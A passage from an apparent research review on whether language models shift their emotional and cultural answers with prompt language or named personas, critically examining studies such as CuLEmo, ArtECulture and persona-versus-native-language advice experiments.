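That reply works for the jobs problem because the wording was irrelevant. On the footbridge, it may matter a great deal that you have to push a man with your own hands. A reader who takes in little besides the numbers could therefore seem to reason well about the jobs problem and poorly about the footbridge. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* similarly concludes that an LX tends to improve decisions when emotion misleads people, as with framing, and to worsen them when people need their sense of what is right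 or normal. It finds little effect on problems of logic or arithmetic. The overview does not discuss the German null results, and its findings on conduct are mixed. People cheated less at dice in an LX in some experiments, but another found no consistent difference. Even so, a general gain in rationality should have improved people's logic too. Vives and his co-workers tested for such a gain in six large studies of well-known reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is, and found that people made those errors just as often in the foreign language.

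## Asking models about feelings in different languages

A researcher can ask a language model, in any language it can process, how it would feel about an insult or a gift, then compare its answers with those of people who grew up speaking that language. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this. It focused particularly on pride, which Americans tend to express more openly than Japanese people, and on shame, which is more common and more acceptable in Japan.

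### Pride and shame in English and Japanese

Some of their tests used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words and phrases. Phrases with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. Different models arrange their embeddings differently, so the researchers compared the distances between phrases within each model. If "I feel joy" is close to "I feel elation" and far from "I feel anger" in both models, then both represent joy similarly.

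Havaldar and her co-workers compared how models arrange 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and four single-language models, one for each language. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement and 0 means no relation, the similarity between Spanish and English was 0.22 across the separate models and 0.63 within XLM-RoBERTa. For Japanese and English, it was 0.06 and 0.49. The researchers concluded that training a model on many languages together makes its arrangement of emotion words in the other languages more like the English one.

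That is plausible, but the single-language models were also trained on different kinds of text, so culture can't account for all the distance between them. With another common measure of distance, the similarity between the Spanish and English models was -0.22. Taken literally, this would mean that emotions close together in one language tend to be far apart in the other. Cultural differences are unlikely to be that large, so the single-language models are probably a poor standard for judging what XLM-RoBERTa lost.

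The team also tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, by measuring how probable it made different sentences. They expected "I feel proud" to be more probable in English and "I feel embarrassed" to be more probable in Japanese after "I received an award in front of my coworkers". They found no consistent pattern across six scenarios. Probabilities are hard to compare across languages, because a longer sentence is usually less probable whatever it means. It is fairer to compare how much more probable "proud" was than "embarrassed" within each language. "Proud" was more probable in all six scenarios in both languages, and the gap was larger in Japanese, the reverse of what the team expected. However, the result would be the same if the Japanese word for "embarrassed" were uncommon.

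The researchers tested the chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 19 questions that should draw different answers in different cultures, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. They asked each question in English after the sentence "You live in Japan", or in Japanese without naming a country, and did the same for the other languages. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, they rated the answers to local-language questions lower than the answers to English ones. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 prompted in Japanese responds like "an American fluent in Japanese but unaware of Japanese culture or values".

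The ratings don't support a claim that strong. Volunteers gave a single score for both what the answer expressed and how natural it sounded, so stilted Japanese could have lowered it. An answer that isn't typically Japanese also isn't necessarily American. One question was about confronting a friend in the friend's home. GPT-4's English answer was that a person in Japan would feel nervous and anxious. Its Japanese answer was that this would be fun and a good way to deepen the friendship, which few Americans would say either. The Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which also covers contests, so the answer may have been about a friendly match.

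Later evidence on Western norms is mixed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave eight models a survey of values, and most leaned towards the United States when the prompt named no country. But *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that models misrepresented Americans' emotions too. It used a survey that 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had answered. The European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, did the opposite when told to answer as European Americans. The paper suggests that post-training, which rewards models for being warm towards users, may be partly responsible.

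### Four hundred questions in six languages

Nineteen questions and eight volunteers are too few to show which languages a model handles well. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, usually written CuLEmo, with 400 questions in Amharic, Arabic, English, German, Hindi and Spanish. The team wrote some situations themselves and got others from web searches and language models, covering topics such as family, food, dress and religion. The questions take the form "How would you feel if...?" and contain no emotion words that would give the answer away. The team wrote them in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results.

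At least five people from the relevant country then answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The countries were Ethiopia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Germany, India and Mexico. The majority choice became the correct answer for that country, so the test treats each country as having one typical reaction. Collecting new answers in every country improved on earlier tests, which often translated English questions and kept the English answers. But the six categories are coarse. Shame counts as guilt, so CuLEmo can't distinguish the two.

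The researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier with prompts in English and in the local language. They ran each version with and without a sentence such as "You live in Germany". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. In each cell, the first number is for prompts that named no country and the second is for prompts that did.

| Country and local language | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, local | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English | Gemini 1.5 Flash, local | Ministral 8B, English | Ministral 8B, local |
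|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Arabic | 55 / 55 | 46 / 48 | 51 / 56 | 54 / 56 | 60 / 61 | 7 / 6 |
| Germany, German | 46 / 51 | 45 / 50 | 39 / 46 | 42 / 48 | 56 / 58 | 67 / 72 |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 48 / 54 | 27 / 29 | 48 / 51 | 52 / 51 | 50 / 49 | 20 / 23 |
| India, Hindi | 37 / 40 | 41 / 40 | 39 / 41 | 37 / 41 | 38 / 39 | 23 / 19 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 63 / 64 | 64 / 65 | 59 / 62 | 65 / 64 | 59 / 57 | 34 / 32 |

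For the United States, where English was the only language tested, GPT-4 scored 58 without the country and 60 with it.

Belay and his co-workers conclude that an English prompt naming the country often works better than a prompt in the local language. The English prompt clearly worked better for GPT-4 in Amharic and for Ministral, a small model, in every language but German. Gemini did about equally well with either prompt. With 400 questions, chance alone could move a score by about five points, so most of the other differences in the table are too small to interpret.

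The researchers also say that naming the country matters a great deal, and report a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their own tables show a drop from 41 to 40. Naming the country in English raised GPT-4's scores by 0 to 6 points and Gemini's by 2 to 7, a modest benefit at most.

The German results need particular caution because they mostly reflect how readily a model answers "neutral" rather than its accuracy about German feelings. The correct answer for Germany was "neutral" for 87 percent of the questions, compared with 50.5 percent for the United States. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87 on the German questions, well above Ministral's 72, the highest score of any model. The answers counted as correct are also doubtful as a description of German feelings, since most German respondents chose "neutral" even for parents arranging their marriage without consulting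 them. Some may have understood "neutral" differently or hurried through the questions.

### An unpaid tip

One question was how you would feel if you did not tip the waiter at a restaurant. The majority chose guilt in the United States, Mexico, Ethiopia and India, and neutral in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. When the prompt named a country, GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six, so it matched the majority answer in four. Belay and colleagues list GPT-4's answers to seven questions, and for six of them it gave the same answer for every country.

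In the English condition for Germany, the prompt tells the model that it lives in Germany and offers the six English labels. In the German condition, the instructions and question are in German, and the labels are *wut, freude, traurigkeit, schuld, furcht* and *neutral*. The researchers don't list GPT-4's answer to the German version of this question. If it was "neutral", which would count as correct, the change from "guilt" could have at least three explanations.

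One possible explanation is that the model has a different emotion repertoire in German. German writers may seldom connect an unpaid tip with guilt, and a German prompt may lead the model to reproduce that pattern. This is the only explanation under which the model would resemble a bicultural person.

The model might instead be less capable in German. It could misread part of the question and choose "neutral" as a safe answer. The test would still count most of these answers as correct, because "neutral" is nearly always the right answer for Germany.

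Or the translation may have changed the question. *Schuld* can mean guilt, but also fault, blame or debt. A diner may feel guilty about leaving no tip without thinking that they are at fault, so the German list offers a slightly different choice. Other CuLEmo prompts have similar problems. The Spanish instructions ask for the emotion you feel most often, while the English ones ask for the emotion that best fits the question. The Hindi list has a word meaning "normal" instead of "neutral".

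CuLEmo can't separate these reasons when a model's answer changes, though some of its scores make one of them much more likely. Ministral got 7 percent of its answers right in Arabic. Guessing at random among six labels would get about 17 percent right, so Ministral almost certainly failed to understand the prompts or to give usable answers. Gemini's scores in Amharic and English were so close that poor comprehension is unlikely, but similar scores don't show whether it gave the same answers in both languages.

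Questions that people everywhere answer the same way would test whether a model understands the language. For example, respondents in nearly every country chose joy for being accepted as a medical student. A model that gets such questions right in Amharic but misses the ones on which Ethiopians and Americans differ probably understands Amharic but lacks cultural knowledge. Asking each question in two wordings in the same language would also help.

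Models can be better at identifying emotions in stories from some cultures than others, even when all the stories are in the same language. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) asked six models to name the emotion in English versions of personal stories from 15 countries. The models did worse on stories from China and Zambia than on those from Austria or Brazil, so weak command of a language can't be the only cause. The gap might still come from translation, since most of the stories were not originally in English.

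### Separating the language from the culture

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, built a test from 1,166 short stories and another 400 with pictures, in seven languages. They first ran the stories through GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept only those for which the models' majority answer varied between languages. They then asked native speakers which of 14 emotions the main character would feel. These models' answers do change with language, at least in the selected stories, and the test can show whether they change in the same way as people's answers.

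The models mostly did not change their answers between languages the way people did. On the stories without pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with native speakers 62 percent of the time in English and 30 percent in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 58 and 36 percent of the time. The Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 stories and the English speakers for 166. Embarrassment and sadness together made up 34 percent of the Japanese answers and 20 percent of the English ones. In English, the 17 models that Dai's team tested chose these two emotions about as often as people did. In Japanese, the models were, if anything, less likely to choose them than in English, typically doing so for roughly 14 percent of the stories, about 20 percentage points below the native speakers.

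This is some of the best evidence that the models lacked a Japanese emotion repertoire, but it depends on how well the Japanese and English emotion labels match. Native speakers rated a sample of the translated stories 9.2 out of 10 for accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the Japanese word for "embarrassment" covers the same feelings as the English one. People would choose a broader word more often.

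Dai and colleagues also varied the language of the instructions separately from the language of the stories. On Japanese stories with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 was right 30 percent of the time with Japanese instructions, 39 percent with Arabic ones and 44 percent with English ones. The stories were the same, so neither their translation nor the model's ability to read them can explain the difference. If the Japanese language had acted as a cue for Japanese feelings, Japanese instructions should have helped. Gemma may have been worse at following instructions in Japanese.

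Using pictures alone removes the need to translate a story. For *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) collected the reactions of English, Chinese and Arabic speakers to 6,792 artworks. All three groups agreed on the main emotion for only 14 percent of the works. The researchers then asked 16 models to predict each group's reaction, usually in that group's language. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with 50 percent correct overall. GPT-5.5 was right 59 percent of the time about English speakers, 42 percent about Chinese speakers and 32 percent about Arabic speakers.

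To see whether the prompt language caused these gaps, Chen's team gave one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, every combination of prompt language and audience. These are the percentages it got right:

| Prompt language | English speakers' reactions | Chinese speakers' reactions | Arabic speakers' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.6 | 49.6 | 37.9 |
| Chinese | 49.0 | 38.7 | 30.0 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 36.4 | 38.0 |

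Switching the prompts from English to Chinese made the predictions worse for all three audiences, by 8 to 11 points. If the Chinese prompts had drawn on a Chinese emotional repertoire, the predictions for Chinese speakers should have improved, or at least worsened less than the others. The model comes from a Chinese company, so poor Chinese is unlikely to explain the drop. The artworks contained no words, but the prompts did, and their Chinese names for the nine emotion categories may have fitted the labels badly.

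The pattern was different in Arabic, where Qwen's predictions worsened by 9 points for English speakers and 13 for Chinese speakers but did not worsen for Arabic speakers. Arabic may therefore have made Qwen worse at the task in general while also moving its answers towards those of Arabic speakers. This is the closest these studies come to showing a shift towards the matching culture. However, the prompts also named the audience, so language was not the only cue, and the result comes from a single model. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which examined emotional expression in models' advice in 12 languages, found that the effects of the prompting method varied substantially from model to model.

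When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen notes on what certain objects mean to Chinese viewers, its accuracy on Chinese speakers' emotion labels rose from 39 to 64 percent. With randomly chosen notes, it still rose to 55 percent. The random notes could not explain the particular artwork, but they did show which emotions were common answers. Much of Qwen's difficulty therefore probably came from a poor sense of which emotions Chinese speakers tend to name, rather than from ignorance of Chinese symbolism. Prompting the model in Chinese did not supply this part of their emotion repertoire.

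Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar advantage for English over Spanish, even though models handle Spanish well. When the models answered the survey as Mexicans or Chileans, all six reproduced the human pattern better with English prompts than with Spanish ones. In CuLEmo, by contrast, GPT-4 and Gemini did about equally well on Mexican reactions in both languages. The results may differ because CuLEmo only requires a model to identify the most common emotion, whereas the survey tests whether it gets the relative strength of several emotions right. Bhattacharyya's team suggests that models may have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text.

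### Ideal feelings in English and Chinese

Most of these experiments asked models to predict other people's reactions, and many named a country or culture. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, came closer to testing language alone. They told GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to feel each of 39 emotional states. They repeated this 100 times for each model in English and in Chinese. In earlier research with people, Americans had rated excited states higher, and calm states lower, than Chinese people did.

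The models gave higher ratings to both excited and calm states when prompted in English. Excited states averaged 4.52 in English and 4.12 in Chinese, while calm states averaged 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. A shift towards American preferences should have raised only the ratings for excited states. When the models described their ideal state in their own words, they also used more words for both excited and calm states in English. Longer answers in English could explain the extra words, but not the higher ratings.

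Hu and colleagues attribute the high ratings to post-training, which they think produces a relentlessly positive "service persona" that hides any cultural differences. ERNIE gave calm states the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 English runs, which is more uniform than any group of people would be. Scores this close to the maximum also make the test less sensitive, because a preference for calm in Chinese could hardly have raised them.

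They conclude that researchers should stop likening models to bilinguals who switch between cultural frames. Their results count against such a switch in these two models. But the contrast assumes that bilinguals switch reliably, and for this they cite Hong, whose fish experiment has been hard to replicate. Zhou and colleagues found no such switch in bilinguals' emotions either. A model whose emotions don't switch in this way may therefore resemble the bilinguals Zhou and colleagues tested more than it resembles the popular picture of a bilingual.

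## Answering in Korean and answering as a Korean speaker

Researchers who want to know how a model would advise a Korean often use an English persona prompt instead of asking in Korean. This shortcut is valid only if both methods produce the same advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Jinhee Won and Xinlan Emily Hu of MIT tested whether they do, using 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum.

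Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the questions in English and in 12 other languages. In the native-language version for Korean, for example, a program translated the question into Korean, the model answered in Korean, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. In the persona version, the model received the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker" followed by the original English question, and it answered in English.

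### The boyfriend who "didn't mean to"

One person asked about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when he gets feedback. GPT-5.5 wrote the questioner a short speech both when it answered in Korean and when it answered as a Korean speaker, and in both the questioner begins by accepting that he meant no harm. In the speech written in Korean, the questioner then describes the effect of his behaviour and hopes that he "won't hear my feedback as an attack". In the speech written as a Korean speaker, the questioner tells him to acknowledge the effect "instead of defending yourself" and warns that if he can't listen, "we're not solving anything".

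GPT-4o rated both answers on five-point scales. For social attunement, meaning attention to the other person's feelings and the relationship, it gave the Korean answer a 5 and the persona's answer a 3. In a separate task, GPT-5.5 had to choose between confrontation, disengagement and redirection, which covers less direct routes such as mediation or compromise. It chose redirection when the question was in Korean and confrontation when asked to answer as a Korean speaker.

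These labels don't describe the two speeches very well, because both speeches address the issue directly with the other person, which is how the instructions defined confrontation. The model made its choice separately, without classifying what it had written, so its choice and its advice can differ.

The example is also only partly typical of GPT-5.5. Across all 12 languages, the model chose confrontation more often as a persona (37 percent of the time) than in the native-language version (29 percent). But its persona answers were usually more socially attuned than its native-language answers. They were 0.26 standard deviations below its ordinary English answers, while its native-language answers were 0.71 below. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a much smaller difference in the same direction. The other six models showed the pattern in the boyfriend example, and so the average does too.

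### Emotional tone and recommended action

Won and Hu also tried two other setups, which help show where the differences arise. In the first, they translated the question into the other language and back before giving it to the model. In the second, they gave the model the question in the other language, but it answered in English. The first three columns below give the average difference from ordinary English answers, in standard deviations. The last gives the share of cases in which the models chose confrontation.

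| Route | Social attunement | Emotional expressiveness | Positive tone | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question and answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.1% |
| Question translated and translated back, English answer | -0.07 | -0.03 | +0.01 | 35.4% |
| Question in the other language, English answer | -0.12 | -0.07 | +0.08 | 30.1% |
| Question and answer in the other language | -0.38 | -0.30 | 0.00 | 28.8% |
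| English question and answer, native-speaker persona | -0.59 | -0.48 | +0.18 | 32.3% |

The persona's answers were about 0.2 standard deviations less attuned and less expressive than the native-language answers. This difference is small. In a random pair with one answer of each kind, the native-language answer would be more attuned about 56% of the time. But the persona's answers contained more positive words, so a researcher who counted only those words would have thought them warmer. The persona's answers also gave less practical guidance, such as what to say and when. On a combined measure of this guidance, they scored 0.98 standard deviations below ordinary English answers, while the native-language answers scored 0.54 below.

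Reading a question in another language hardly changed the tone of the models' answers. Most of the change appeared when they also answered in that language. But those answers were then translated into English, which can flatten their tone. Won and Hu found little difference when they repeated their analysis with only the best translations of the questions, but they did not check the translations of the answers this way. A useful control would be to translate ordinary English answers into Korean and back, and see how much expressiveness they lose.

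For the choice of action, by contrast, reading the question in another language accounted for most of the shift, from 35.4 to 30.1 percent. Translation of the answers can't explain this, because the models replied with one of three English labels. The language of a question therefore seems to affect what models recommend, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 38 percent of the time when the questions were translated back into English and 19 percent of the time when they were in the native-language version. For one of Google's Gemma models, the figures were 26.1 and 25.5 percent.

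The shift also depended on the language. The models chose confrontation 23 percent of the time in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and 34 percent of the time in German, Dutch and Swedish, the same as in English. If East Asians prefer less direct ways of handling conflict, cultural frame switching would produce roughly this pattern. The persona prompt had a similar but weaker effect, lowering the figure for the three East Asian languages to 28 percent.

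Won and Hu warn against reading the results as evidence about communities of speakers. The results describe how models respond to different prompts, and nobody asked Koreans what they would do about the boyfriend. To show frame switching, the researchers would need Korean people's choices for the same dilemmas, and the models' answers would have to move closer to those choices when the question is in Korean. Without that comparison, a fall in confrontation might only mean that models respond more cautiously in languages that differ a lot from English.

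The Korean questions may also have sounded odd. The researchers chose among candidate translations by looking for one that translated back reliably into the original English. For "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?", they ended up with a version that used the plain word for parents and an impersonal ending typical of written Korean, although other candidates used the honorific word that Koreans normally use for their own parents. English has no such distinction, so translating back could not reveal the problem. A question written by a Korean might have been a stronger cue to Korean culture.

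The persona prompt is ambiguous in another way. A native Korean speaker who answers in English is an LX user, so a model might play the part by writing plain, unemotional English. The model might also change its style when given any persona. The researchers could have checked this with the prompt "You are a native English speaker", but they did not include it. When they tried other wordings on a smaller set of questions, the model still gave less practical guidance with the persona. But expressiveness and attunement dropped less when the prompt added that the speaker currently uses the language.

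### Chinese and English prompts

The best-known evidence that language alone shifts a model's answers towards the matching culture comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025). They gave GPT and Baidu's ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. Some tests measured social orientation, which is independent if a person puts their own goals first and interdependent if they give more weight to relationships and shared norms. Others measured cognitive style. Someone with an analytic style tends to blame a colleague's mistake on the colleague, while someone with a holistic style is more likely to consider the workload or unclear instructions. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to be more independent and analytic, and Chinese people more interdependent and holistic.

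Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese. The shift extended to practical advice, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). In Chinese, a model was more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" than one about "your peace of mind". When the researchers told a model in English to answer as a Chinese person, its answers shifted in the same direction. This is consistent with the model having a Chinese frame that either the language or the role can activate.

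Each model answered every test 100 times in each language. Answers from 100 people would show how a population varies, but repeated answers from one model mainly show how consistently it responds to the same question. They can establish that the model answers that question differently in Chinese, but not that it would do the same with other questions on the same theme.

Sun and Wang (2025) make a related criticism in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. They point out that the original tasks contained only 4 to 12 questions each, and that Lu and colleagues had not released them. Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 new questions for each of four similar tasks and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Language had no overall effect on any of the four tasks. A few models shifted on some tasks (GPT on two, for example), but none did so consistently.

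This is a useful test of whether the original finding generalises, but not an exact replication. Sun and Wang asked the models to give reasons for their answers, which might have changed the answers. In the task about explaining people's behaviour, they also told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If that instruction influences the answers more than the language of the prompt does, it would have hidden the effect they were looking for. Their result for that task is therefore weak evidence against Lu and colleagues, though not all their other results have this problem.

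Hu and colleagues also tested perception and explanation in the experiment that asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 about their ideal feelings. Separate image generators from the same companies drew the landscapes. The table gives the averages for English and Chinese prompts and the gap between them in standard deviations. The last column compares the direction of the gap with the known difference between Americans and East Asians.

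| Measure | English | Chinese | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | 8.91 | 10.71 | 0.49 | As in people |
| Height of the horizon | 530 | 523 | 0.17 | No reliable difference |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 10.90 | 10.06 | 0.36 | Opposite |
| Blaming a worker's lateness on the individual | 4.74 | 4.68 | 0.23 | As in people |
| Blaming it on the group | 2.93 | 3.05 | 0.34 | As in people |
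| Pairing things by relationship | 7.04 | 7.10 | 0.03 | No reliable difference |
| Choosing the bigger smile as the ideal one | 73% | 65% | 0.17 | As in people |

East Asians tend to pay more attention to the background of a scene. Chinese prompts led the image generators to add more to their landscapes, but led GPT-4o and ERNIE to mention less in their descriptions. Hu and colleagues suggest that models write more when prompted in English, which would explain why they listed more objects, even if culture had no effect. The explanations for a worker's lateness did shift as Lu and colleagues would predict, but the differences were small.

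In the pairing task, the two models' average score barely changed between English and Chinese because their individual scores moved in opposite directions. A model might pair a seagull with the sky, where it flies, or with a dog, because both are animals. East Asians more often choose the first kind of pair, so scores for such pairs were expected to be higher in Chinese. ERNIE's score instead fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese. Since the average barely changed, GPT-4o's score must have risen, from about 7.3 to 8.9.

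ERNIE's own results are also hard to reconcile with a general Chinese frame. In Chinese, it put less of the blame for lateness on the individual, as expected, but it also relied less on relationships when pairing things. In people, blaming the individual less and pairing things by their relationships are supposed to belong to the same holistic style. If Chinese prompts had activated that style in ERNIE, it should have done more of both.

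### Naming a culture compared with using its language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared language with stated culture on a larger scale, putting 63 questions from two international surveys to 10 models in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt, and first-language speakers corrected the translations. In one version, the model answered in the local language from the perspective of "a human". In another, it used the same language but took the perspective of, for example, an Egyptian person. In the third, it answered in English from the Egyptian perspective.

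For each question, the researchers checked whether the models' answers varied between countries in the same way as people's. Egyptians give religion more importance than Chinese people do, so a model that switched frames should rate it higher in Arabic than in Chinese. These are the average correlations between the models' answers and people's for the two surveys, the Hofstede Values Survey Module and the World Values Survey:

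| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, named culture | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, named culture | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The models' answers best matched those of people in a given country when the prompt named the culture in English, and switching to the local language made the match worse. On the World Values Survey questions, the answers varied between countries almost as much when only the language changed as when the models were told in English which culture to represent. But the variation caused by language had little to do with the differences between people in those countries.

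When the models answered the World Values Survey in Chinese as "a human", their overall answers correlated at 0.38 with those of Chinese people, but at 0.81 with those of Germans and 0.78 with those of Americans. Telling them in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person raised the correlation with Chinese people to 0.53, still below the 0.76 for Germans. If the models switched frames, changing the language to Chinese should have made their answers resemble those of Chinese people more than those of Germans, or at least brought them clearly closer to those of Chinese people.

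Language alone did work for some topics, with average correlations of 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.62 for the acceptability of casual sex. Answers to these questions differ greatly between countries, which makes the pattern easier for a model to reproduce. The translations might also have raised the correlation for casual sex. The official German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners, which is more specific than the English wording. Germans in the survey answered the same version, so its wording could have pushed people and models in the same direction. But the models also did well on this question when they answered in English with a named culture, so wording can't explain the whole match.

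Naming a culture can also produce caricatures. When Gemini described an ideal job from the perspective of a Dutch person, the job was organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and fields of tulips. When responding as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". A stereotype may still improve the match with a survey if it gets the direction of a cultural difference right, so these correlations don't show that the models understand the people they imitate.

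Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran their tests in late 2024 and April 2025. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern in six models, including the newer GPT-5. They compared the models' answers to the Hofstede survey with those of Americans and Chinese people. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the total distance between the models' answers and Chinese people's by 15 percent. Telling the models in English to represent China reduced it by 30 percent, and the same instruction in Chinese reduced it by about 22 percent. As in the larger study, when the prompt already named a culture, also switching to its language did not help.

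The models behind that average differed widely. GPT-4.1 came close to the Chinese pattern when the researchers just asked the questions in Chinese, as the frame-switching account predicts. GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models stayed closer to the American pattern with every kind of prompt, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company. The researchers also changed the survey to ask how "the average person" feels. A model could therefore do well by describing what is typical of a country, even if it would not give different advice to someone who lives there.

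### Claude and Gemini in opposite directions

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a valuable job offer abroad, but ageing parents at home need support. Two other models scored the advice from 1 to 5, with higher scores for advice that put the individual before the family or community.

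The design separates language from stated culture. For an Indian user, the question might be in Hindi, in Hindi with the sentence "I am from India", or in English with the same sentence. An English version that named no country served as the American baseline, and its advice scored 4.23 on average. Switching to the local language without naming a country lowered the average to 3.94, and naming the country but keeping the question in English lowered it to 3.71. But the scoring instructions told the judges where the user came from, so they may have expected advice to an Indian to sound less individualist.

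That problem does not arise when the English and local-language prompts name the same country. In the local language, Claude's advice scored 0.14 points lower than in English, while Gemini's scored 0.14 higher. GPT-5.4's scored 0.09 higher, which was not a reliable difference. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the local language shifts Claude's advice towards deferring to the group and Gemini's towards autonomy, while GPT-5.4 responds only to the country.

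The evidence for three different mechanisms is weak. GPT-5.4 shifted in the same direction as Gemini and about two-thirds as far, so the two may not differ. Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions, which is more interesting, but both shifts are small and based on only ten dilemmas, translated into the local languages with Google Translate. The judges were also comparing advice in different languages, and they may not have applied the scale the same way in each.

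Even a reliable shift in one direction would not be frame switching, because different countries should pull a model in different directions. In the study's survey figures, India is near the group-oriented end of the scale and Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries, so Hindi should have lowered the scores and Japanese should have raised them. Averaged across the three models, Hindi lowered them by 0.12 points and Japanese raised them by 0.13. German also brought the advice closer to the survey figure, but Portuguese, Russian and Korean moved it further away, and Chinese and Spanish made almost no difference. This is about what one would expect if the local language had no systematic connection with local values.

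In the survey figures, Japan has the maximum score of 5 on the question about divorce. According to the study's description of the scale, this would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the same extreme answer. That is hardly possible, so the figures were probably calculated in some other way. The study's main finding, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, therefore deserves less confidence than its statistics suggest. The comparison between languages within each model doesn't depend on the survey figures.

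### What could reconcile the results

These studies all find that changing the language changes a model's answers. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, had already found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but different values in Chinese and English. The studies differ on whether the change brings a model closer to the people who speak the language.

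The disagreement may arise partly because translation affects each question differently. If switching to Chinese moved a model's answer to each question at random towards either the Chinese or the American pattern, all the answers in a four-question task would move in the same direction one time in eight. With 30 questions, the movements would mostly cancel out, as they may have in Sun and Wang's experiments. This could explain a misleading result on a single short task, but it is a poorer explanation for Lu and colleagues' findings, which were in the same direction across seven tasks and two models. Those findings may instead depend on the particular models or on something the questions had in common.

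Differences between models probably matter too. A study that tests only GPT-4o may find a shift towards the Chinese pattern, while one that tests only ERNIE may find the reverse. Averaging the two can then make it look as if language has no effect. Post-training could cause these differences, since each company decides for itself how its assistant should treat users in other languages. None of these studies tested this by comparing a model before and after post-training.

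Naming a culture is also a much clearer instruction than writing in its language. A user who asks for an Egyptian's perspective has specified whose view to give, while a prompt in Arabic might come from an Egyptian, a Moroccan or a student in London, and may simply be a request for help. The model can reasonably answer with its usual values in any language. This would explain why naming a culture generally works better, but not why adding the matching language sometimes makes the result worse. As in the emotion tests, the reason may be that models follow instructions better in English or know more about other cultures from English text.

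Language alone may affect a model's answers more where writers in that language take a distinctive position. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* on research in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered models' training data and could influence their answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A model can learn this difference from its training text without acquiring a general Chinese outlook that also affects how it gives advice or whether it pairs a seagull with the sky.

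Clist and Hong's experiment resembles the models' behaviour more closely than frame switching does. They randomly assigned Chinese students in Britain to a language, and English changed the students' answers considerably without making them similar to those of British students. The models Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested also answered differently in each language, but their answers did not become much more like those of its speakers. The causes may be unrelated, since English could weaken the influence of the students' first culture, whereas the models' answers were close to those of Germans and Americans in almost every language.

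## Moral dilemmas put to models in several languages

Some researchers have directly asked whether language models show a foreign language effect. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on moral dilemmas in six languages and found that the models' biases changed with the language. This doesn't settle the question, because a model's answers can vary between languages for other reasons.

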